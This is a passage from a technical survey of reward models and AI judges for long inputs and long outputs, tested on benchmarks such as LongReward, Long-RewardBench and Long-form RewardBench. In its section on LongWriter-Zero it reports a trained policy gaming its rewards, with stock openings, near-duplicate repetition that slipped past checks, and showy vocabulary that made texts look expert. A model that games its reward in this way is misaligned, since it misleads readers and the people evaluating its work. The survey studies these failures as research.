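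The completeness score could correct this, but only if GLM-4 extracts the line about recall costs without seeing Clause 14. The recursive book summaries of 2021 faced the same difficulty. Even if GLM-4 extracts the line, completeness is only a quarter of the reward. A three-point lead on completeness would raise Summary A's average by 0.75, and Summary B could cancel that by scoring one point higher on each of the other three qualities.

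LongReward thus assumes that the labeller can recognise an important passage in isolation, and that the support for a true statement is all in one place. These assumptions held often enough to help with the questions in the 464 pairs. Leaving out either faithfulness or completeness lowered agreement with people to 57.8%, about the level of the reward model that was not given the document. Leaving out helpfulness or logicality lowered it by only three or four points.

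### What training on the scores achieved

For training, Zhang, Hou and colleagues took 10,000 documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, in English and Chinese, from the data Zhipu AI had used to train GLM-4. GLM-4 wrote a question and an answer for each. The researchers fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, on these answers and on general conversations. Each model then wrote ten responses to every question. LongReward scored all ten, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair for DPO.

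The best and worst of ten responses usually differ more than two random responses, so these labels were probably right more than 66.2% of the time. However, as in any best-of-N selection, the top response may be the one LongReward overrates most.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the trained policies by comparing their responses with reference answers. The table gives its average ratings out of 100 for some of the tasks.

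| Labels used for DPO | Questions on one document | Questions on several documents | Summaries | All long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: none | 66.1 | 44.5 | 39.6 | 55.0 |
| Reward model without the document | 65.0 | 49.6 | 42.7 | 56.2 |
| LongReward | 67.8 | 55.8 | 43.2 | 59.9 |
| GLM-4-9B: none | 68.4 | 50.9 | 42.1 | 56.6 |
| Reward model without the document | 67.5 | 57.4 | 48.2 | 59.9 |
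| LongReward | 71.9 | 58.8 | 48.5 | 62.1 |

LongReward raised the overall ratings by 4.9 and 5.5 points. On questions about a single document, it clearly outperformed the reward model that ignored the document, whose labels made both policies slightly worse. For summaries, its advantage was only half a point for Llama and 0.3 points for GLM-4-9B. Perhaps most of the improvement in the summaries was visible without the source. It is also possible that GPT-4o could not detect the rest because it graded against a reference summary. If the reference omitted the recall exception, Summary A would get no credit for including it.

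A second test checked whether the document supported the policies' claims. GPT-4o-mini split responses to 260 questions into single facts and checked each against retrieved passages. For Llama, the share of supported facts rose from 91.9% to 92.9%, and the number of facts per response rose from 22 to 33. Multiplying these averages suggests that a typical response contained about 1.8 unsupported facts before training and 2.3 afterwards. For GLM-4-9B, the figures are 1.6 and 1.8. A faithfulness score based on a proportion can rise despite such an increase, because one false statement in ten gives 9.0 and one in twenty gives 9.5. The number of false statements may matter more than the proportion to a reader who will act on a contract summary.

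This test also works much like LongReward's faithfulness check. Both check one fact at a time for support in a few retrieved passages, so a statement that Clause 14 supports but Schedule 4 contradicts would probably pass both.

Two of the researchers then compared responses from the trained Llama policy and its starting model on 50 questions, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained policy in 54% of cases and the starting model in 8%, and called the rest ties. On faithfulness alone, the trained policy won 32% and lost 4%, and on completeness it won 26% and lost 10%. These human judgments are encouraging, but the raters had designed the scoring and applied its four criteria before giving their overall verdict. The documents averaged over 35,000 words or Chinese characters, and one person would need more than 100 hours to read all 50 in full. Zhang, Hou and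 colleagues describe the raters as familiar with the test set, which is a weaker standard than an expert having read the whole document.

The training documents came from nine domains that the researchers do not name. Their published examples include a research paper on a language model, a report for the United States Congress and a screenplay. Some of this material is demanding, but no lawyer or doctor judged any of the responses.

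### A reward model trained on 33,000 labels from o3

LongReward needs tens of calls to GLM-4 for every response, so using it throughout reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. A trained reward model needs far less. In *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) built one for responses that must stay true to a source, using 33,000 preference pairs labelled by OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

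A third of the pairs were answers to questions based on retrieved web pages, a third were descriptions of restaurants based on structured data from the review site Yelp, and a third were summaries of BBC news articles. For each source, two models drawn at random from a pool of twelve wrote a response. The labeller compared the two on four metrics:

- Hallucination covers claims that the source does not support.
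- Comprehensiveness covers how fully the response uses the source and answers the request.
- Verbosity covers needless length.
- Attribution covers references to the source, and applies only to the web questions.

The researchers prompted o3 to give most weight to the first two. It read everything in one go, without splitting the source or checking statements one by one, then judged the two responses on the metrics and named an overall winner. The researchers ran it three times on each pair and kept the majority choice. This design assumes that the labeller can reliably compare two whole responses, which GLM-4 had failed to do in the 464-pair test. The assumption is safer here because o3 is a stronger model and the sources are much shorter. Zhang, Song and colleagues call the setting "long-context", but they limited the reward model's input to 4,096 tokens, about one-seventh the length of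 the supply contract.

To check the labels, three annotators with a college background in journalism compared 100 pairs from each source, using the same metrics. Their majority choice matched o3's for 77% of the web answers, 83% of the restaurant descriptions and 82% of the news summaries, or 81% overall.

The researchers do not report how often the three annotators agreed with one another, so readers cannot tell how much of the 19% disagreement is o3's error and how much is ordinary difference of opinion. The average could also hide concentrated errors like Labeller 2's. If one pair in ten depended on a buried exception, a labeller that agreed with people on only 30% of those pairs and 87% of the rest would still agree with them 81% of the time overall. A sample of 300 pairs would contain about 30 such cases, and the researchers would need to know which ones they were to notice the problem.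 Measuring agreement also fails to detect details that both o3 and the annotators missed, although this is a modest worry for a short news article.

Zhang, Song and colleagues then used o3's labels on 1,500 further pairs as a test set. Eight existing reward models chose the same response as o3 in only 73–78% of pairs, although they score 89–94% on RewardBench, a standard test made up mostly of short exchanges. The model with the lowest RewardBench score agreed with o3 most often. The researchers' own classifier reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with o3 in 85.9% of pairs, with 92.0% on restaurants, 85.6% on news and 80.2% on web questions.

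These scores measure agreement with o3, which favours the new model because it learned from o3's labels. Its agreement with people could be different. If o3 matches people on 81% of the test pairs and the reward model matches o3 on 86%, the reward model could match people on anything from 67% of pairs, if it disagrees with o3 only where o3 matches people, to 95%, if it disagrees only where o3 doesn't. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, it would match people on about 72%. The existing reward models' agreement with people could also differ from their scores. Some of them learned from human labels and may have disagreed with o3 for good reasons.

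The last step was reinforcement learning on two small Llama models. The judges compared each trained policy's responses with those of its starting model.

| Policy and reward model | Wins according to the reward model | Wins according to o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, new reward model | 90.5% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, best existing reward model | 78.3% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, new reward model | 88.4% | 81.1% |
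| Llama-3.2-3B, best existing reward model | 77.3% | 71.6% |

The reward models always gave higher win rates than o3 did. On web questions, the new reward model gave the smaller policy a win rate of 83.6%, while o3 gave it 72.4%. This eleven-point gap shows part of the drift, since the reward model had diverged from o3, its labeller, after only 30 training steps.

The table cannot show the other part of drift, between o3's judgments and intended quality, because o3 both supplied the labels and judged the result, and no person compared the trained policies' responses. If the policy learned to write in a way that o3 rates highly but readers do not, o3 would score the change as an improvement. The 16-point advantage over the best existing reward model has the same weakness, since only one of the two reward models was trained on o3's labels.

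Better evidence comes from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions with known answers that require combining facts from several passages. Neither was in the training data. Training raised the larger policy's score from 38.3 to 48.1 on HotpotQA and from 14.6 to 26.4 on MuSiQue. Using the reward model to pick the best of four responses from the untrained policy helped almost as much. The reward therefore reflected more than o3's preferences, at least for questions with short answers. It is unknown whether the same is true for a sixty-page contract, since the training data contained no contracts, court rulings or clinical records.

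### Rewards for very long outputs

LongReward and OpenGenAlign deal with responses that must be faithful to a source. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used three rewards to train a model based on Qwen2.5-32B to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens, usually without a source document.

The length reward uses AI feedback. Another language model, QwQ-32B, reads the request and predicts a suitable range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A text within the range scores 1. A shorter text scores its length divided by the lower limit, so 1,350 words would score 0.5, and the reward falls steadily above the upper limit. The writing reward comes from a classifier reward model trained on human preference labels to score fluency, coherence and helpfulness. The format reward checks layout and penalises repeated content, because a policy could otherwise reach the right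 length by writing the same paragraph several times.

These rewards have different numerical scales, and a plain average would let the one with the largest numbers dominate. The training algorithm therefore samples a group of texts for the same request and compares each text with its group, separately for each reward:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The final advantage is the average of the normalized advantages for length, writing quality and format. A text whose writing score is one standard deviation above the group average and whose length score is one below has a final advantage of zero if its format score is average. This stops length from overwhelming quality, but it also fixes the trade-off between them without regard to what a reader needs. If every text in a group is about equally well written, the formula magnifies trivial differences in writing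 score until they count as much as a real failure to meet the length requirement.

Wu, Bai and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, and they describe several ways the policy exploited the rewards. Some texts began with stock openings such as "Early morning...", which the writing reward model scored highly. Others repeated earlier passages with small changes that the repetition check missed. The policy also inserted sophisticated vocabulary that made texts seem more expert without adding content. Stronger checks reduced the most common exploits but did not eliminate them. The inserted vocabulary is a particular problem in specialist writing, where a reader who is not a lawyer may take legal vocabulary as a sign of legal knowledge.

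The final model scored well on every test, but many of the judges were closely related to the models used in training. On Arena-Write, the researchers' own set of 100 writing requests, it had an Elo rating (based on wins and losses) of 1447, compared with 1343 for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the model from which the researchers had built their writing reward model. On WritingBench, a smaller Qwen model fine-tuned on human ratings scored it 8.69 out of 10 overall and 8.8 for politics and law. The researchers warn that such a small judge may be vulnerable to tricks with words and sentences.

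Training without a planning step before the answer lowered the Arena-Write rating from 1221 to 668, but the WritingBench score only from 8.12 to 8.04. At least one of these two judges must be a poor measure of how much the planning helped.

The researchers also used judges from outside the Qwen family. GPT-4.1 compared responses to about 200 real requests and gave LongWriter-Zero win rates between 62% and 98% against six other models. Three annotators with undergraduate degrees repeated the comparison for two of the six. They called more ties than GPT-4.1 did but still favoured LongWriter-Zero. The gains are therefore unlikely to reflect only the preferences of Qwen judges. None of the judges checked facts in detail, and the writing reward does not cover detailed factual accuracy either, so the score of 8.8 for politics and law does not show that a lawyer could rely on the drafts.

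### When the judge repeats the labeller's mistakes

A judge related to the labeller can distort an evaluation by sharing its preferences or its errors. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of shared preferences in *Preference Leakage*. They trained copies of the same small model on responses written by different large models, then had those large models compare the copies. Each judge tended to favour its own student, the copy trained on its responses. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the score was 23.6%, which corresponds to one judge giving a student 62% of wins and the other giving it 38%. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges came from the same series as the models that wrote the data, and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related.

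In OpenGenAlign, o3 supplied only labels, so the policy never imitated its writing. Li and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, training with DPO on each large model's preferences, and found a leakage score of only 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 53% and 47%. An effect of that size is far too small to explain a win rate of 87.7%. However, the test used short prompts and a single round of DPO, and longer optimisation against a reward model could transfer more of the labeller's preferences.

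LongReward trained policies on GLM-4's scores and evaluated them with GPT-4o. Using a judge from another company helps correct for shared taste, but much less for shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 short preference pairs in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Each model was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

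Suppose that a labeller and a judge are each wrong on 8% of pairs. If their errors were independent, the judge would repeat 8% of the labeller's mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would repeat about 60% of them. The evaluation would still catch some of the labeller's mistakes, but it would underestimate how often they occur.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges to which n judges with average error correlation ρ are equivalent:

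effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three frontier models, this gives an effective number of 1.4 votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an effective number of 2.18 for a panel of nine judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected in the whole test.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps to use models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. In the later test by Hossain and colleagues, the error correlation between frontier models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier models and small open models was only 0.07, but the small models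 were right on only about two thirds of pairs, so most of their disagreements with a strong labeller would be their own mistakes. Changing the type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automatic judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

None of these measurements come from evaluations of the three long-text pipelines, so the correlation for contracts could be higher or lower. Long documents also add one cause of shared error that is unrelated to how the models were trained. If the labeller and the judge receive the same five passages from the same search system, and Schedule 4 is not among them, both will accept the sentence about the liability cap, even if different companies built them.

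## Reward models tested on long inputs and long answers, 2025–2026

Neither LongReward nor OpenGenAlign tested a trained reward model on whole long documents. Two later benchmarks use much longer texts. Long-RewardBench, from October 2025, tests reward models on short responses about inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, which is like judging a short summary of the supply contract against all sixty pages. Long-form RewardBench, from March 2026, tests them on responses that are themselves long, some over 30,000 tokens, which is like judging a twenty-page memorandum on the contract. Neither benchmark focuses on professional judgement, which specialist tests such as LegalRewardBench cover.

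### Short responses about long inputs

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) introduced Long-RewardBench in *LongRM*. They took long texts, questions and reference answers from existing collections and had several language models answer the questions. An automatic metric scored each response against the reference answer, and these scores determined which response counted as better. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs and 900 ranking items that require a model to order two, three or four responses. The tasks include summaries, citations, code, mathematics and questions about documents.

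The researchers often produced worse but plausible responses by damaging the input of the model that wrote them. They removed documents that contained clues, added thousands of tokens of distracting text, or cut away part of the source. A model that never received Schedule 4 would write something like Summary B, so the benchmark includes relevant omissions. However, the better response in a pair typically scored 40–80% higher than the worse one. Summaries A and B differ by a single exception, so they are harder to rank than most pairs in the benchmark.

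The metric for summaries was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with the reference in the same order. Suppose the reference sentence is "Liability is capped at the annual price, except for recall costs." The false sentence "Liability is capped at the annual price, even for recall costs" shares ten of the eleven words and scores 0.91. The true sentence "Recall costs are unlimited; all other claims stop at the annual price" shares only four words in order and scores 0.35. ROUGE-L is therefore unreliable when the meaning depends on one word. Most labels in the benchmark are probably sounder than this example suggests, because the worse response often came from a model with a damaged input.

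Tang and colleagues first tested four generative models on two tasks, with 150 pairs in each of seven length intervals. The best model, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, was right on nearly 100% of questions about a single document when the context was less than 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, or about eight pages of the contract, all four models scored below 50%. None consistently did better at greater lengths.

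Some scores were too low to be guesses. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B got 0% on the reasoning task, where tossing a coin would give about 50%. The most likely explanation is that the model did not produce usable verdicts, which the benchmark counts as errors. When the researchers read the models' outputs, they found three kinds of failure:

- The model did not give its verdict in the required format.
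- The verdict ignored the document.
- The model's reasons contradicted its verdict, as if it had praised Summary A for including the recall exception and then chosen Summary B.

These failures would affect training differently. A developer can detect and discard a verdict in the wrong format, which loses some data but does not train the reward model on a false label. A well-formatted verdict that ignores Schedule 4 enters the training data as an ordinary preference label.

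The sharp drop at 4,000 tokens also depends on the choice of models and tasks. On the full set of pairs, Llama-3.3-70B was right 74.9% of the time at that length, and six of the eight untrained comparison models scored above 50%. Llama-3.3-70B then fell to 32.8% at 32,000 tokens, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B did best at the greatest length, 128,000 tokens, with about 81%. The mix of tasks may explain part of this pattern. In the benchmark as a whole, questions about a single document make up about 4% of the items at 4,000 tokens and 45% at 128,000, so differences in scores between lengths also reflect differences in tasks.

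### Comparing the scores with chance

The overall score covers both pairs and rankings. The table's separate figures for each are approximate because they were calculated by weighting each task by its number of items.

| Model | Type | Pairs | Rankings | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | | 50% | 24% | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative | 59% | 21% | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Generative | 63% | 19% | 42.7 |
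| Qwen3-8B | Generative | 41% | 20% | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-8B after LongRM training | Generative | 61% | 25% | 43.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 72% | 26% | 50.1 |
| The same classifier after long-text training | Classifier | 72% | 31% | 52.4 |

Random choice scores 37.5 because a random order is completely right half the time with two responses, one time in six with three, and one time in 24 with four. These rates average 23.6%, and (1,000 × 50% + 900 × 23.6%) / 1,900 = 37.5%. The best generative model with eight billion parameters scores 6.4 points above chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 3.4 points above it.

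Even this small advantage is uncertain. In an appendix, Tang and colleagues define the ranking score differently, as the share of responses in the correct position. A random order would then score 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which raises the overall chance score to 43.4. If the results use this definition, the trained Qwen3-8B scores at chance and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores below it.

Another problem with the rankings is that every generative model scored below chance (50%) when there were only two responses to put in order. The best reached 39.1%. Format failures could explain the generative models' scores but not the Skywork classifier's 41.0%, because a classifier always returns a number. On 300 items, 41.0% is about three standard errors below chance, so either the classifier or the labels have a systematic fault. The results for pairs are easier to interpret.

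### Training a reward model on long inputs

Tang and colleagues tried two standard ways of extending a reward model's context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. One rescales how the model represents the positions of words, and the other fine-tunes it on long texts. Both helped somewhat on long inputs but made the model considerably worse on short ones. The researchers then developed LongRM, which has two training stages.

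The first stage shortens long texts to get reliable labels. The researchers pick out the passages that a question depends on. They give a strong model only these passages, the question, the reference answer and a response written by a weaker model. The strong model scores the response and explains its score. The researchers then put the discarded passages back, which can bring the text up to 128,000 tokens, and train the reward model to give the same judgement from the full text.

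For the contract, the strong model would receive Clause 14, the line in Schedule 4 and the definition of Recall Costs. With only about a page to read, it could easily see that Summary A is better. The reward model would then have to reach the same conclusion from all sixty pages. This method works only if someone already knows which passages matter. Existing question collections can include that information, but a new contract does not, and finding the line in Schedule 4 is the hard part.

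LongRM's training on summaries is also poorly suited to contracts. Tags in the prompt mark one section of a long text, and the reward model must judge a summary of that section while ignoring everything else. This can teach the model to find the marked section, but it doesn't teach the model that a passage outside the section can change what the section means.

The second stage deals with verdicts that contradict their reasons. Several strong models score each response separately and explain their scores. The researchers treat the judgement with the most agreement as the preferred one and the judgements with the least agreement as rejected ones. They train the reward model on these with a variant of DPO:

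loss = −log sigmoid((β / |J_w|) × log π(J_w) − (β / (V × |J_l|)) × Σ log π(J_l) − γ)

Here J_w is the preferred judgement, J_l is each of the V rejected judgements, and π(J) is the probability the reward model assigns to the text of judgement J. Dividing by the length |J| keeps a judgement from scoring lower merely because its explanation is longer. The constant γ sets the target margin for training. Tang and colleagues used two rejected judgements for each preferred one.

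If most of the strong models miss the recall exception, however, the one that notices it supplies a rejected judgement.

The two training stages took at most 36 hours in total on eight GPUs. They raised Qwen3-8B's overall score from 31.3 to 43.9, although its accuracy on the short texts of RewardBench fell from 81.5% to 78.1%. At 32,000 tokens, about the length of the contract, its accuracy on pairs rose from 23.4% to 53.3%. Most of that gain could come from better formatting. If the model was guessing before training whenever it gave a usable verdict, about 53% of its verdicts were unusable, and learning the format alone would have raised its accuracy to 50%. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the trained model was right on only 52–56% of pairs.

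The researchers also tested whether a LongRM model could help train another model. For each of 4,000 prompts, a policy wrote two responses and the reward model picked one as a training example. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, rose from 35.0 to 35.9 when the LongRM version of a reward model picked the examples, and fell to 34.6 when the original version did. On summaries, as LongBench measures them, the two versions led to almost identical scores, 9.26 and 9.27.

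### Frontier models on the same pairs

Tang and colleagues tested models that were current in 2025. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested newer models on 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench with contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table compares their accuracy on these pairs with their results on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the correct response in short but difficult pairs.

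| Judge | JudgeBench (short) | Long-RewardBench pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 71.8% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 70.8% |

GPT-5.6 was right on about 81% of pairs at every length, so the collapse at 4,000 tokens is not an inherent limit of language models. The evidence for the longest texts is thin because only 17 pairs had contexts of around 64,000 tokens. Subramanian also ran each judge only once, and the standard errors on 243 pairs are between two and three percentage points.

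Results on short pairs did not reliably predict results on long ones. Opus 5.5 was the best judge on JudgeBench but scored about 11 points below GPT-5.6 on the long pairs. Reasoning before the verdict added almost nine points to GPT-5.6's accuracy on JudgeBench but only 1.4 on the long pairs. One possible reason is that reasoning helps a judge check a difficult solution but does little to help it find a passage it has overlooked. However, the labels still come from automatic metrics, so some of the remaining errors may be cases where the judge was right and the metric was wrong.

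Jev 1.14 is a decision model, which returns probabilities for fixed options without writing text. The strongest decision models were about as accurate as GPT-5.6 without reasoning on short tests, but 10–12 points less accurate on the long pairs. Small decision models did worse. Kev-4B, which has four billion parameters, was right on 78% of pairs at 4,000 tokens but only about 58% at 8,000. A cheap reward model for contracts may therefore still show the early drop in accuracy that Tang and colleagues found, even though the best AI judges no longer do.

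Context limits can also make a capable judge model score poorly. Subramanian counted an input as an error if the model rejected it. Two decision models with 32,000-token windows scored only about 46% overall, but they were right on 70–74% of the pairs that fit in their windows.

### Long answers

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models on long answers in five categories: general questions, questions based on retrieved passages, conversation, writing, and mathematical reasoning. The better responses average 3,208 tokens and the worse ones 2,741.

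The math problems have verifiable answers, so a rule could decide which response was correct. For the other four categories, GPT-4o wrote a list of weighted criteria for each request and scored the responses against them. The researchers selected one response and three that had scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the higher-scoring response with each of the other three, and the item entered the benchmark only if that response won every comparison. A reward model passes an item only if it also prefers that response to all three alternatives.

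No person decided which responses were better in these four categories, so errors that GPT-4o and Gemini share remain in the labels. The labels also depended on how the researchers asked for them, so a high score means agreement with a particular labelling procedure. When GPT-4o had to select the best of the four responses to a general question directly, it picked the labelled winner only 46.5% of the time, although its own scores had helped to choose that winner. Its overall score was 60.9%, below the best classifiers.

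In the four categories with AI-made labels, the winning responses are also 33–55% longer on average than the losing ones. Most winners came from large commercial models and most losers from smaller ones. Huang and colleagues point out that longer answers often contain more useful information. But a reward model that simply preferred longer answers, or the style of a large commercial model, could do well on such a test.

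The classifier Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B scored highest, at 74.9%. GPT-4.1 scored 74.6%, and Claude Opus 4 and a 70-billion-parameter classifier both scored 74.4%. These scores are too close for their order to be informative. The Skywork classifier scored 87.5% on general questions, where most of the other models listed scored below 62%, but only 57.3% on questions based on retrieved passages, where most of them scored higher.

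### Longer answers or more alternatives?

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models are much weaker on long answers than on general text. Their table includes results from two tests with shorter responses, which can be used to check that conclusion. In *RewardBench* (2024), a model picks one of two responses, so guessing gives 50%. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), it mostly picks one of four, where guessing gives 25%. Sixteen models in the table have scores on all three tests.

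| Test | Responses | Task | Average score of the 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Short | One of two | 89.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | Short | Mostly one of four | 70.5% |
| Long-form RewardBench | Long | Mostly one of four | 69.2% |

The average score is 20 points lower on Long-form RewardBench than on RewardBench, but it is already almost 19 points lower on RewardBench 2, where the responses are short. Across all 22 models in the table, the average difference between RewardBench 2 and Long-form RewardBench is only 1.5 points. Seven models do better on the long answers, and the leading classifier scores 74.9% on both benchmarks.

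Choosing from four responses could account for most of the fall. Suppose a reward model scores the better response higher in 89.3% of single comparisons. To pass an item with four responses, it must score the best one above each of the other three. If the three outcomes were independent, it would pass 0.893³ = 71% of the time. The outcomes are related because all three comparisons include the same response, so the fall from this cause should be somewhat smaller. RewardBench 2 also has different prompts, which may be harder.

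The scores don't support the claim that long answers are much harder to judge in general. However, the tests differ in many ways besides length, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of length. Some models' scores also fell much more than average. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, for example, scored 73.9% on RewardBench 2 and 65.4% on the long answers.

### Errors in different parts of a long answer

Huang and colleagues also ran a controlled test that placed the same kind of error at different points in an answer. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two otherwise identical copies of an answer, inserting a false or harmful sentence at a chosen position in one and a similar but true or harmless sentence at the same position in the other. Longer answers had more insertion points, about one per 1,000 tokens, and the test had 7,200 pairs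 in total.

This design removes the differences in length and style that complicate the main benchmark. It also makes the correct label certain, provided the inserted statements really are true or false as intended. Developers can similarly insert errors to audit a reward model before using it in training.

The researchers tested one generative model, GPT-4o, and one classifier, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. GPT-4o was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000–2,000 tokens and generally less accurate on longer ones. It detected errors near the beginning or end more often than errors in the middle. This resembles the "lost in the middle" effect that Liu and colleagues described in 2023, in which language models use information at the start and end of a long input more reliably than information in between.

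The classifier was steadier as the answers grew longer, but it detected late errors more often than early ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that its training may be the cause. The two texts in a training pair share a prompt and differ only in the response after it, so the classifier may learn to focus on the later part of its input.

In a twenty-page memorandum on the contract, GPT-4o might overlook a false statement on page ten about the liability cap, and the classifier might overlook one on page two. If the reward depends mainly on the end of the memorandum, training will put more pressure on the policy to get the conclusion right than to get the earlier analysis right, even though a reader might rely on both.

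The test included only two models, both from 2024, so the differences between them may not apply to classifiers and generative models in general. It also covers only errors that are present in the text, whereas Summary B has an omission but no false sentences. The damaged inputs of Long-RewardBench resemble this problem more closely.

### Classifiers and generative models

The two benchmarks seem to lead to different conclusions about which reward models to use. Tang and colleagues report that reward models fail on long inputs and that even 70-billion-parameter models do little better than small ones. Huang and colleagues report that classifiers are often the best reward models for long answers, including one with only three billion parameters.

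Classifiers did well on both benchmarks, and much of the apparent disagreement about model type arises because Tang and colleagues' main results cover only generative models. They tested two classifiers separately, which scored 47.6 and 50.1 before any long-text training. Both did better than every generative model in the main results, including those with LongRM training. On pairs alone, the Skywork classifier was right 72% of the time, compared with about 61% for the trained Qwen3-8B.

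Part of their advantage is that they always return a usable number. Huang and colleagues found that Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, a generative model fine-tuned to compare pairs, gave invalid output 68.8% of the time when it had to select from four responses. On Long-RewardBench, the same model scored 49–60% on the pair tasks but almost zero on rankings. It had learned to choose between two responses and couldn't follow instructions for a different task. These failures are a good reason not to use the model for ranking, but they are weak evidence about how well it understands long texts.

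Ties also lower generative models' benchmark scores. GPT-4.1 scored 74.6% on Long-form RewardBench when it selected the best response from a set, but 53.1% when it rated each response separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 69.0% to 29.2%. The models often gave several responses the same rating, and the benchmark counts a tie for first place as an error. In training, a generative reward model that rates contract summaries from 1 to 10 could give both A and B an 8, and the policy would learn nothing about Schedule 4.

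Generative models do better when judging requires working through a problem. On the mathematical answers, most classifiers were right about 70% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 90.2% of the time. Mathematics was also the only category with just two responses per item. It takes a short piece of reasoning to infer from Clause 14 and Schedule 4 that recall costs have no limit, so the best reward model for conversation or creative writing may not be the best one for contracts.

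Subramanian's results further weaken the case for generally preferring models that write no text. On long inputs, GPT-5.6 was clearly more accurate than every decision model he tested. Its accuracy of 81–83% is also about ten points above the Skywork classifier's result on the benchmark's full set of pairs, although the two figures come from different samples.

Larger reward models also tend to score higher when the training recipe stays the same. On Long-form RewardBench, one pair of classifiers built from Llama-3.1 by the same developer scored 74.4% with 70 billion parameters and 71.5% with eight billion. Another such pair scored 73.9% and 66.5%. Differences in recipe and generation can matter more than size, which is why a newer three-billion-parameter model came first. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 reward models could evaluate the notes that a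 language model keeps while it reads a long text in segments, with contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Newer models also did consistently better than their predecessors on this task, whatever their size.

Classifiers and generative reward models also respond differently to the length of their training texts. Huang and colleagues created 30,000 preference pairs, divided them into four groups by length, and trained models on each group. The classifiers performed about equally well on long answers whichever group they were trained on, while the generative models tended to do better after training on longer texts. Developers whose labeled texts are mostly short may therefore get more from a classifier, at least for general writing. The test did not cover long source documents, and a classifier trained on short texts may never have learned to look for evidence in them.

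### Long answers with expert labels

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) criticise Long-form RewardBench as potentially circular because AI generated most of its labels. Their own benchmark, LongJudgeBench, uses labels from expert annotators. It covers research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and clinical systematic reviews, and the texts average about 9,250 tokens.

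Qwen3-Max with reference material to help it judge agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time, the best result among 32 combinations of judge and prompt. The average over all combinations was 56.4%, and GPT-5.2 averaged less than 54% with every kind of prompt. Perfect agreement is not a realistic standard, because some of the experts' labels are subjective, especially for creative writing, and a judge must also match their ties exactly. The tests did not include GPT-5.6 or Opus 5.5.

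As with inputs, longer texts were not always harder to judge. Chen and colleagues divided each of six datasets into four groups by length and tested four strong judges. Accuracy generally fell with length in three of the datasets. It did not fall consistently in the other three, and some judges did better on longer creative writing.

One example suggests how a long answer can mislead a judge. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long and covered the software in detail, but it had only a few sentences about the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A memorandum that describes every clause of the supply contract but barely mentions recalls could be overrated in the same way.

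Reference material raised the judges' average agreement from 53.3% to 58.7%, but the gains were very uneven. Agreement rose from 54.9% to 81.7% on chains of reasoning, where the judge could compare the final answer with the correct one, but stayed near 50% on clinical reviews. Rubrics raised agreement from 54.8% to 70.8% on one set of research reports but lowered it slightly on the clinical reviews. Some judges were also inconsistent on the clinical reviews. In 55.6% of pairs, GPT-5.2 picked the text in the same position before and after the researchers swapped the order.

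## AI judges compared with lawyers and doctors, 2025–2026

LongJudgeBench's experts judged work ranging from creative writing to clinical reviews. For contracts, court rulings and clinical records, it is more useful to compare AI judges with lawyers and doctors assessing work in their own field. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that made this comparison had very different results. In one, an AI judge gave high marks to rulings that examiners failed. In another, a legally trained reviewer found the AI judge's ratings fairer than those of human assessors.

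### A written exam for procurement judges

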